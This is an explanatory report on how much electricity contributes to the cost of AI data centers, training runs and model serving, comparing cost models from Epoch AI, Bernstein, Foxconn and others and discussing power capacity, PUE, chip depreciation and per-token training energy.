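# Electricity in the Cost of AI Computing, and Whether Energy Efficiency Limits AI Progress

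## How electricity becomes computation, and how both are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run on specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers, large buildings full of computers. Electricity costs far less than the chips and buildings, but since about 2024 the companies have said that they cannot get enough of it. Linglan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, said in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability". A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as two LED light bulbs, while one AI chip uses hundreds. Whether electricity holds AI back, and whether chips closer to the brain's efficiency would speed it up, depends on a few quantities that people often confuse.

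### Units of electricity and computation

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the usual unit on an electricity bill, is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 700 watts, so it uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours in a day at full power. The human brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour in a day. Wires and power plants limit how much power a site can draw at once, while the site's bill is mostly for the energy it uses over the month.

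Whole sites need bigger units. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

Computation also has an amount and a rate. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on numbers stored in 8 bits, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Dividing that speed by the chip's 700 watts gives its energy efficiency, about 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule. This figure assumes the chip runs at its rated speed, which it seldom does in practice because it spends time waiting for data. Chips usually work faster on numbers with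 fewer bits, so two chips are comparable only at the same precision, meaning the same number of bits per number.

AI companies use chips both to train models and to run them. In training, the chips adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its training data well. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer users. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a single chatbot response takes around 10<sup>14</sup>, so one training run uses as much computation as about a trillion responses. A billion people sending three messages a day would take about eleven months to receive that many responses.

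In practice, a response takes far more energy than the chip's specification implies. At 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule, a response of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP should take 35 joules, or 0.01 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's estimate for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is 0.6 watt-hours, about sixty times as much. Part of the gap is the share of the energy for developing the model that the estimate includes, and part is the power used by the rest of the building. Most of the remainder probably arises because chips run well below their rated speed while generating an answer.

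The last distinction is between capital cost, which a company pays once to build and equip a site, and operating cost, which it pays to keep the site running, electricity included. Suppose a company buys a server for $300,000 and keeps it for five years, the average life that *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes for AI servers. Spread evenly over those years, the purchase has an amortized cost of $60,000 a year, before any return to investors. Leaving the server idle lowers the electricity bill but not the amortized cost.

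### From the substation to the chip

A large data center typically takes its power from the grid at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts. Long lines lose less power as heat at high voltage because the same power needs less current. At the site's substation, transformers (coils of wire around an iron core) lower the voltage so that cables can carry the power around the site. Smaller transformers near the buildings lower it again, to a few hundred volts.

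If the grid fails, backup batteries in an uninterruptible power supply take over at once and supply power until generators, mostly diesel, have started. Operators rarely use either but need both to reach the reliability they promise, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. Recently, batteries have also been used to smooth demand from AI training. Thousands of chips training one model compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power demand jumps up and down. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* mentions repeated swings of more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, and batteries can absorb much of this before it reaches the grid.

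The current then reaches the racks, cabinets about the size of a refrigerator. One common Nvidia rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) in 18 servers. Power supplies turn the alternating current into direct current, and regulators next to each GPU lower the voltage to about one volt. Inside the GPU, billions of transistors switch on and off, moving a little electric charge each time.

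Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which the site must remove as fast as the power comes in. In newer buildings, liquid flowing through metal plates picks up heat from the servers and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

So a good deal of the power never reaches a GPU. Epoch AI has estimated how much for a site full of NVL72 racks running at its peak, by multiplying three ratios. The servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs inside them. All the computing equipment together, with the network switches and management machines, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. The whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The product is 2.44, and the GPUs' share is one part in 2.44, or about 40%. For a site drawing 100 MW, the division looks like this:

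| Use of the power | MW (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41 |
| Other parts of the servers (general-purpose processors, links between chips, storage) | 22 |
| Equipment outside the servers (network switches, management machines) | 9 |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 29 |

The top three rows add up to about 71 MW, which is the site's IT capacity, the power available to servers, storage and network equipment. The site's total power divided by its IT power, 1.4 here, is its power usage effectiveness (PUE). A site that used all its power for IT equipment would have a PUE of 1.

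Operators normally report PUE as an annual average, and published averages vary. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 from a worldwide survey of operators, though new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory model an average of 1.45 for all US data centers in 2024, but only 1.145 for those that serve AI. Cooling accounts for much of the difference. According to the IEA, it uses about 7% of the electricity in an efficient data center of the largest class and over 30% in a less efficient company data center.

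Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 for an AI site describes the moment of highest demand rather than the average over a year. It is also the midpoint of two sources, only one of which looked specifically at AI data centers, so it may be somewhat high. With a ratio of 1.145, the GPUs in the same racks would get half of the site's power. Epoch AI's older assumptions for H100 servers, a factor of 1.82 for the other hardware and a PUE of 1.14, give 48%. It seems reasonable to use 40% when sizing a grid connection and closer to half when estimating a year's energy.

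PUE covers only the overhead, so it doesn't measure how efficiently the chips compute. An operator who switches to chips with twice the FLOP per joule halves the energy per computation, but the PUE stays roughly the same. At a PUE of 1.145, removing all the overhead would save less than 13% of the site's electricity, so any large improvement has to come from the computing equipment or the software.

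### Capacity, consumption and AI's share of both

Capacity, measured in gigawatts, is the most power that a site or a set of chips could draw. Consumption, measured in terawatt-hours, is the energy they used over a period. Converting one to the other requires average utilization, which nobody has measured well.

Smith and colleagues build their forecast of US data center electricity use up from single servers. They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that training servers run at 80% utilization. They assume that inference servers, which answer users, will reach only 20% utilization by 2030, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hour and many sit idle the rest of the day. If a busy server drew its full rated power, a training server would average 84% of its rating and an inference server 36%. These inputs come mostly from conversations with industry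 experts, and the forecast is sensitive to them. Raising both the idle power and the utilization of inference servers to 30% adds a fifth to the forecast for all US data centers in 2030.

Epoch AI estimates that whole AI sites typically use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity. Smith and colleagues cite around 50% for data centers in general, but they measure against the grid connection that a site has requested, which includes spare equipment and safety margins. A site that can draw 100 MW and averages 70 MW uses 0.61 TWh in a year, but the grid must still be able to supply the full 100 MW.

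The usual estimate of AI's worldwide power capacity at the end of 2025 is about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data center. The estimate is therefore the power needed if every chip ran at full load at once. It excludes chips from small manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq. The chip counts, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, include chips that customers had received but not yet switched on, with no explicit deduction for retired chips.

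The total is certainly higher now, though nobody seems to have published a precise update. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote only of "tens of gigawatts", adding that the power requirements of data centers have roughly doubled every year. At that pace, 30 GW would become 42 GW by the middle of 2026 and 60 GW by the end. Epoch AI's survey of individual large AI sites allows a second estimate. It uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and a 2026 version listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT capacity, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the survey covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September. If those sites also had 44% of the power, the world total would be around 46 GW. This is rough, since the September figure refers to a list of 86 sites, and newer sites get more computation out of each watt. Somewhere between 40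 and 60 GW is a fair guess for late 2026.

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while use by AI-focused data centers rose 50%. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA data to attribute 155 TWh of the total to AI-focused data centers. That is about a third of all data center use and about 0.5% of the world's electricity, compared with 1.5% for all data centers. The division is imprecise because ordinary data centers also run some AI.

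Spread over a year, 155 TWh is an average of about 18 GW. The 30 GW figure for chips is higher because it describes the end of a year in which the stock grew quickly, includes chips still waiting to be installed, and assumes that everything runs at full power.

For the United States, Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh, based partly on forecasts of server shipments. Training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024, and serving took the rest. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused sites probably use around 2% of US electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning by Ostrovsky's figures.

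Other totals for data-center electricity use differ mainly in what they include. S&P Global's figure of 788 TWh for the world in 2025 is about 60% above the IEA's, and Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026), a Harvard-led team's total for the United States was only 82 TWh over the twelve months from May 2024, because it covered only 403 "hyperscale" sites, the largest class. Gartner's forecast, as IANS reported it, gives both 104 GW of "power demand" and 447 TWh of consumption for 2025. A constant load of 104 GW would use 911 TWh in a year, so the 104 GW must be capacity, about half of it in use on average.

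Announced projects are an even poorer guide. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, bases its US scenarios partly on them, and its estimates for 2030 range from 383 to 793 TWh. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton treats that range as a noisy signal of where developers want power. He points out that an announced project uses no electricity until the developer has secured land, equipment and a grid connection.

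## What an AI data center costs per year, and how much of that is electricity

Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI data center in the United States, and servers make up 60%. Both figures come from Epoch AI's May 2026 model of a typical site with 1 GW of IT capacity, owned by a hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, that build data centers on the largest scale). The site takes all its power from the grid, and all its servers are GB200 NVL72 racks, from the Nvidia generation after the H100. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion to build and equip the site and $0.9 billion a year to operate it. With the $38 billion spread over the years of use, the total is $8.5 billion a year.

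### Turning a purchase price into a yearly cost

Dividing the price of a server by its years of use gives too low a yearly cost, because the investors who paid for it also expect a return on their money. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each capital cost by a capital recovery factor. It works like the payment on a mortgage: equal yearly payments that return the whole sum, with interest, by the end of the equipment's life. For a yearly return *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is

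*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for facilities. Its rate of return is the average that companies in the computer services industry owe their lenders and shareholders. One combination that gives both factors is a 9% return, a server life of five and a half years and a building life of 14 years. With these values, a million dollars' worth of servers costs about $240,000 a year, of which $182,000 covers wear and the rest is the investors' return. The return is more than 40% of the yearly charge for buildings, because the investors' money is tied up for longer.

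### The model line by line

Servers account for 60% of the $8.5 billion annual cost, or $5.1 billion. Each year's charge for servers is 24% of their purchase price, so that price is about $21 billion. The rest of the $38 billion is network equipment, also charged at 24% a year, and facilities, charged at 13%. After operating costs are subtracted, capital costs are $7.6 billion a year, so network equipment must account for roughly $3 billion of the purchase price and facilities for roughly $14 billion.

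| Component | Purchase price ($ billion) | Cost per year ($ billion) | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 21 | 5.1 | 60% |
| Network equipment | 3 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Facility, substation and outside cables | 14 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Energy | – | 0.6 | 7% |
| Maintenance, labor, land, tax and water | – | 0.3 | 4% |
| Total | 38 | 8.5 | 100% |

The network figure is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting rounded numbers, so the network's purchase price could be off by $2 billion. The order of the three largest items is more certain, because Epoch AI also lists servers, facility and network in that order elsewhere.

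The facility's cost comes from a construction index published by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, averaged over the main US markets, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling. The same line of the table also includes the substation, which Epoch AI priced from a grid operator's cost guide, and the fiber cables that link the site to other data centers.

The smaller operating costs include maintenance, labor, land and tax. Maintenance is based on an industry estimate for the life of a building, and labor is the number of employees multiplied by typical wages. Land doesn't wear out, so its only yearly cost is the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Tax is low partly because most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and many also reduce property tax. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled a 100 MW site and found that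 losing the typical state incentives would reduce its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by $338 million.

The electricity bill is one multiplication:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

The first number is the IT capacity, 1.14 is the yearly average PUE, and 0.71 is the average utilization, taken as the mean of four estimates. Multiplying these by the hours in a year gives 7.1 TWh. The price of 8.34 cents per kWh is the 2024 average for industrial customers, with each state weighted by its number of data center projects. Prices have risen a little since then. theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat* gives a US industrial average of 8.71 cents for May 2026, which would raise the bill to $0.62 billion and leave the share at 7%.

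Energy is about two-thirds of the site's operating costs, so electricity can be a company's largest running expense even when it spends nine times as much each year on servers. theCUBE Research also cites a model by David Leitch of ITK Research, which covers a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100 chips. Leitch put energy at about 9% of the total cost over four years and 32% of cash operating costs. His figure for the share of total cost is close to Epoch AI's, although the chips are a generation older. His figure for the share of operating costs is half as large, presumably because he counts more expenses as operating costs.

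Server prices are more uncertain than the electricity bill. A GB200 NVL72 rack draws 132 kilowatts, so 1 GW can power at most about 7,600 racks, and $21 billion for servers works out to at least $2.8 million per rack. In ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America*, an American buyer pays just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks, or about $2.6 million each. theCUBE Research quotes a price of $3.9 million per rack, with everything included, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that price, the computing hardware would cost about $30 billion instead of $24 billion, and electricity's share would fall to 6%.

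### Why Bernstein and Foxconn report a bill twice as high

Two estimates from people close to the industry put the electricity bill for a gigawatt of data center capacity at $1.3 billion a year. Press reports are the main source for both estimates, and they leave out some of the assumptions.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, estimated that a gigawatt of GB200 racks costs $35 billion to build, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is $5.9 million per rack, of which $3.4 million goes to computing hardware and $2.5 million to physical infrastructure.

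The other is from Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's servers. Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported Liu's figures, and Mujtaba relayed them in English in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Liu put the cost of building a site with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, at up to $47 billion, with about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Liu added that the value the hardware loses each year is six times the annual cost of electricity.

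Rasgon used a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year, which costs $1.31 billion at that price, so the estimate assumes full power day and night. The gigawatt must also be the power of the whole site, since adding Epoch AI's 14% for cooling and losses would bring the bill to $1.5 billion. Liu's price isn't in the report, but the same arithmetic fits. If a one-gigawatt site averaged 71% of its capacity, a bill of $1.3 billion would imply a price of 21 cents, well over twice what American industry pays.

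Liu's statement about depreciation implies $7.8 billion a year, six times the $1.3 billion for electricity. That could be the whole $47 billion spread evenly over six years, or the $32 billion for the racks alone spread over about four. Either way, electricity would be one-seventh, or 14%, of depreciation and electricity combined. This share leaves out the investors' return and every other operating cost.

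Putting all three estimates through Epoch AI's method, with its two capital recovery factors and $0.3 billion for the smaller operating costs, makes them comparable:

| | Epoch AI | Bernstein | Foxconn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | GB200 | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
| What the gigawatt covers | IT equipment | Whole site | Whole site |
| Cost to build and equip ($ billion) | 38 | 35 | 47 |
| Computing hardware in that ($ billion) | 24 | 20 | 32 |
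| Electricity share with each one's own bill | 7% | 16% | 12% |
| Electricity share at 8.34 cents and 71% utilization | 7% | 7% | 5% |

Estimates of electricity's share differ almost entirely because they assume different electricity prices and hours of use. Epoch AI's assumptions seem better for a US site that buys from the grid, since hardly any site runs at full power all year and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour is far above the industrial average.

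The building costs differ more than they appear to, because Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt counts only the power for IT equipment, not cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts a site's total power at typically about 1.3 times that of its IT equipment, so $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity is about $29 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The same publication gives a higher estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware.

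Electricity's share is lowest for Foxconn's site because the new racks cost more per watt. Nvidia has cited $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Rasgon attributed to the company looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips. Liu's figure for Vera Rubin supports that explanation. If the cost per watt keeps rising, electricity will become a smaller part of the total with each new generation, unless electricity prices rise just as fast.

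### What would change electricity's share

The 7% depends on several uncertain assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing them in Epoch AI's model. The totals for three-year and seven-year lives are Epoch AI's own, and the others are calculated from the breakdown above, with a 9% return as the starting point.

| Change to the model | Total per year ($ billion) | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
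| No change | 8.5 | 7% |
| Electricity price doubles | 9.1 | 13% |
| Electricity costs 30 cents per kWh | 10.0 | 21% |
| Servers and network last 3 years | 13 | 5% |
| Servers and network last 7 years | 7 | 8% |
| Investors require 6% | 7.7 | 8% |
| Investors require 15% | 10.1 | 6% |
| Nvidia sells at production cost | 5.6 | 11% |
| Nvidia sells at production cost and electricity price doubles | 6.2 | 19% |

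Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by only 7%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues got a similar result from their model of a 100 MW site, which starts from Epoch AI's capital costs but also includes revenue and taxes. In that model, doubling the price lowers the site's lifetime value by $441 million, or a little over 4%. Losing state tax incentives would lower it by less, and moderate tariffs on servers would lower it by less than half as much.

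Electricity prices differ by more than a factor of three between countries. Medium-sized business customers paid about 7.5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in Finland and 25.5 in Ireland in the second half of 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported by theCUBE Research. At the Irish price, about 30 US cents, electricity would rise to a fifth of the yearly cost. A large data center would negotiate a lower price, so 30 cents is closer to an upper limit than to what an operator in Dublin pays.

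theCUBE Research calls the 7% figure a trap. A company chooses when to replace its chips, the argument goes, but others set its electricity price and can raise it suddenly. Its best example is PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and charges for keeping enough power plants available. That charge went from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29. For a gigawatt of demand the increase comes to $108 million a year. This is a painful addition to an electricity bill of $591 million, but it is 1.3% of what the site costs. Price risk is a good reason to sign a long contract, and it doesn't make electricity a large part of the total.

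A higher cost of capital lowers electricity's share of the yearly cost, because it raises the yearly charge for everything a company buys up front. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a cost of capital of 6% after inflation for the big technology companies, which have plenty of cash and borrow cheaply. A smaller company that pays 15% would have a higher total cost and a lower electricity share. Even if investors asked for no return, the share would only reach 9%.

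Chip margins affect electricity's share more. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after paying for the goods it sold, is about 70%. Rasgon calculates that its gross profit is about 29% of the cost of building an AI data center, or half of the spending on computing hardware. Removing that half from Epoch AI's model cuts the yearly total by $2.9 billion and raises electricity's share to 11%. At a gross margin of 50%, which Rasgon assumes for custom chips that suppliers make for a single large customer, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks, and electricity's share would be about 9%.

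Nvidia's production cost still includes other companies' profits. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and memory makers earn a profit on it. Rasgon estimates that the foundry, which makes the processor itself, receives only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. Even if all the servers and network equipment were free, the site would still cost $2.7 billion a year, and electricity would be only 22% of that.

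### How long AI chips keep their value

Most hyperscalers now spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts, according to theCUBE Research, which uses five years in its own calculation for a GB200 rack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace the chips after four years, an assumption they call controversial. The choice greatly affects reported profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If computing hardware makes up the same share of that spending as in Epoch AI's model, it will cost about $430 billion. The yearly expense would then be $71 billion if spread over six years, or $107 billion over four.

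A chip can run for six years, but people disagree about whether it will still earn enough by then to justify the space it takes up. Those who expect short lives point to the pace of new releases. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two, and rental prices for old chips fall as better ones arrive. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent upgrades among the reasons AI data centers are so expensive. Those who expect longer lives point out that old chips can still do less demanding work. A company can train models on its newest chips and use the older ones to serve users, which is roughly what Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their model.

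Cheap electricity makes it worthwhile to keep chips in use for longer. In May 2026, the lowest on-demand price for renting a GB200 chip was $10.50 an hour. The chip's share of the rack's power, including cooling, is about 2.1 kilowatts, which costs 17 cents an hour. If the rent fell by 95%, it would still be about three times the cost of the electricity.

The rent must also pay for the building, staff and maintenance. In Epoch AI's model, everything other than computing hardware costs $2.7 billion a year, or about 80 cents per rented hour if customers rent the chips 70% of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues take $10 an hour as the average rent for a new GB200 chip. From there, the rent would reach 80 cents after almost nine years if it fell by 25% a year, but in under four years if it halved each year. A six-year life requires that rents fall by no more than about a third each year.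 The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast rents will fall, which depends on the demand for AI and the supply of chips, and no one has predicted either well.

This calculation assumes that the owner always has room for more chips. When a site can't get more power, each old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use to do more computation, so the owner may replace the old chip long before its rent falls to 80 cents.

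Falling rents also raise electricity's share of the cost as a chip ages. The capital recovery factor assigns the same capital cost to every year, although a new chip rents for far more than an old one. If rents fall by 25% a year over a six-year life, and the owner recovers the cost of the chips in proportion to the rent, electricity would be about 5% of the site's cost in the first year and 12% in the last. This is one reason the operator of an old cluster may worry more about its electricity bill than the builder of a new one does.

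The building's useful life is also uncertain. Dividing a gigawatt by the number of racks gives about 170 kilowatts of site power per rack in Rasgon's estimate and about 280 in Liu's, which is for chips one generation newer. A hall wired and cooled for the older racks may need expensive changes to hold the newer ones. If the whole facility lasted only as long as its first servers, the yearly cost would be about $10 billion, and electricity would be about 6% of it.

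### The equipment that delivers power and removes heat

Powering a data center's chips costs more than the electricity bill shows. The site also needs transformers, switchgear, batteries, backup generators, chillers and pumps, most of which would be unnecessary if computers used little power and stayed cool. The cost of this equipment depends on the maximum power the site can draw, so using less electricity in a given month lowers the bill but not the equipment cost.

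In Rasgon's breakdown, mechanical and electrical systems account for close to one-third of the cost of building the site. Generators and turbines are about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%, and many smaller items make up the rest of that third. These systems are nearly 80% of what Rasgon counts as physical infrastructure. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a less authoritative compilation of industry figures, gives a lower share of 60–65% for a standard US hyperscale building, with 40–45% for electrical systems and 20% for cooling.

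In Epoch AI's model, the facility, substation and cables cost about $1.8 billion a year. If 60–80% of that is for power and cooling equipment, the equipment costs $1.1–1.4 billion a year, which is 13–17% of the site's total yearly cost and about twice the electricity bill. Electricity and this equipment together make up 20–24% of the total.

Even this range leaves out the power supplies and voltage regulators inside the racks, which the model includes in the cost of the servers. Rasgon expects spending on power components in each rack to rise to seven or eight times its current level as data centers move to 800-volt designs by 2027.

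The combined share is the better guide for judging more efficient chips. If a new chip did the same work with half the power at the same price, the lower electricity bill would save about 3.5% of the yearly cost. A company building a new site for such chips could also install about half as much power and cooling equipment, which would bring the total saving to 10–12%. In an existing building, that equipment is already paid for, so the owner would benefit from needing less of it only by using the spare power to run more chips.

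## Electricity in the cost of training a model and of serving it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud companies at a price that includes electricity. To find electricity's share of their costs, one has to work out how much electricity a training run or an answer uses, then compare the cost of that electricity with everything else the developer pays for.

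### The cost of a training run

The most detailed estimate of training costs comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It covers 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it came out. Developers seldom publish what a run cost, so the study starts from chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) and a database of 142 hardware prices.

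A run doesn't use up the chips, so it should pay only for the value they lose while it lasts. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value because better ones keep appearing, at 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A chip is then worth 72% of its price after one year and 52% after two. The cost takes two steps:

value at start = purchase price / 10<sup>0.14 × years since the chip became available</sup>

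hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The purchase price includes each chip's share of its server and of the network. The last two terms multiply to 0.32, so the hardware's value is falling at a rate of 32% a year when the run begins. The loss over a full year is only 28%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value, but most runs are too short for the difference to matter.

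Electricity is a single product:

electricity cost = price per kWh × rated power × fraction of it drawn × PUE × chip-hours

Rated power here covers the whole server. The study assumes that GPUs draw 75% of it on average and that TPUs, Google's own AI chips, draw 43%. It uses a PUE of 1.1 for the largest companies and 1.25 for others, and the average US industrial electricity price for the year.

An H100 illustrates the formulas. With its share of the server, storage and network, it costs a large buyer about $31,000, so the hardware charge for a new one is $1.15 an hour. The H100 and its share of the rest of the server are rated at about 1.27 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rounded US industrial price, and a PUE of 1.1, electricity costs 8.4 cents an hour, or 7% of the combined hardware and electricity cost. For a two-year-old H100, the hardware charge is 60 cents an hour and electricity's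 share is 12%.

Averaged over the AI models that Cottier and colleagues studied, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, other server parts 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%. Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt site implies a share close to that 9%, with electricity making up 9% of the yearly cost of servers, network and electricity, the only items Cottier and colleagues count. Electricity is 7% of the site's total yearly cost, which also includes the building and the return owed to investors.

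The most expensive models in the study, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published an equally detailed breakdown for the leading models since. The individual cost estimates are also rough. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimate for a training run on GPUs accurate to within a factor of three or four, and pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives about twice as much on average. For Meta's OPT-175B, one of the few models with a published cost, their method gave $0.7 million, compared with a reported $2 million. If the true costs were twice the estimates and the electricity figures were right, energy's share would be under 5%.

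### Why GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million and its training $40 million

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost $40 million, including electricity. The gap comes from the chips' age and the length of the run.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Suppose it used Nvidia's A100 chips, as is widely believed, and trained for three months. The A100 came out in May 2020, and the study allows 90 days for delivery, so the chips were about 21 months old when training began. By the study's formula, they were then worth 57% of their original price, or about $455 million. At a rate of 32% a year, they lost 8% of that value, or $37 million, during the three months of training. Adding a few million dollars for electricity brings the total to roughly $40 million.

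The developer needed $800 million for hardware before training could start, so the purchase price shows who can afford to compete. The $40 million measures what the model cost, since the chips were later used for other work. Electricity for the run should be compared with the $40 million. Dividing it by the purchase price would give less than half a percent, because that compares three months of electricity with hardware that lasts for years.

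### Experiments and staff

A developer tries many ideas before the final training run, and some of the attempts fail. For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of this earlier work and of the people who did it. They assumed that a model's total computing is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

The estimate of staff costs had to rely on the lists of contributors in each model's research paper, which name 25 people for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4. It is the number of people multiplied by the time each probably spent on the model and by a median compensation of $330,000 a year, including company shares. Staff accounted for 29–49% of the full development cost, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom probably did little.

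Energy's share falls from 9% to 2–6% almost entirely because salaries are added to the total. Experiments use hardware and electricity in about the same proportion as the final run, so including them barely changes the ratio between the two.

More recent accounts cover whole companies instead of single models. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for serving users. Awesome Capital's (2026) repost of Epoch AI's figures puts computing at 57–70% of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Excluding the cost of serving, Anthropic spent $7 billion, 41% of it on things other than computing. Staff must account for less than that 41%, which is still within the range for the older models.

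Anthropic has grown much larger since then. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a stock market listing, that it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its expenses were therefore about $17.5 billion. The research firm Sacra puts computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 56% of those expenses. Leaving out a $2 billion charge for matching donations raises the share to 64%.

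### Electricity per token in training

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually state costs per million tokens. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives the cost and energy of training on H100 chips. It puts the cost of an H100 at $1.42 an hour for its owner, before profit from renting it out. Its energy figures include the processors, network and storage around the chips, as well as cooling and losses in the building.

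The table applies a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to two of their results, one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion.

| | GPT-3 175B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Energy per token | 2.46 joules | 8.8 joules |
| Energy per million tokens | 0.68 kWh | 2.44 kWh |
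| Electricity per million tokens | 5.5 cents | 19.6 cents |
| Total cost per million tokens | 54.2 cents | $1.95 |
| Electricity's share | 10% | 10% |
| Tokens in the full run | 300 billion | 15 trillion |
| Total cost of the full run | $162,000 | $29.1 million |
| Electricity for the full run | $16,000 | $2.9 million |

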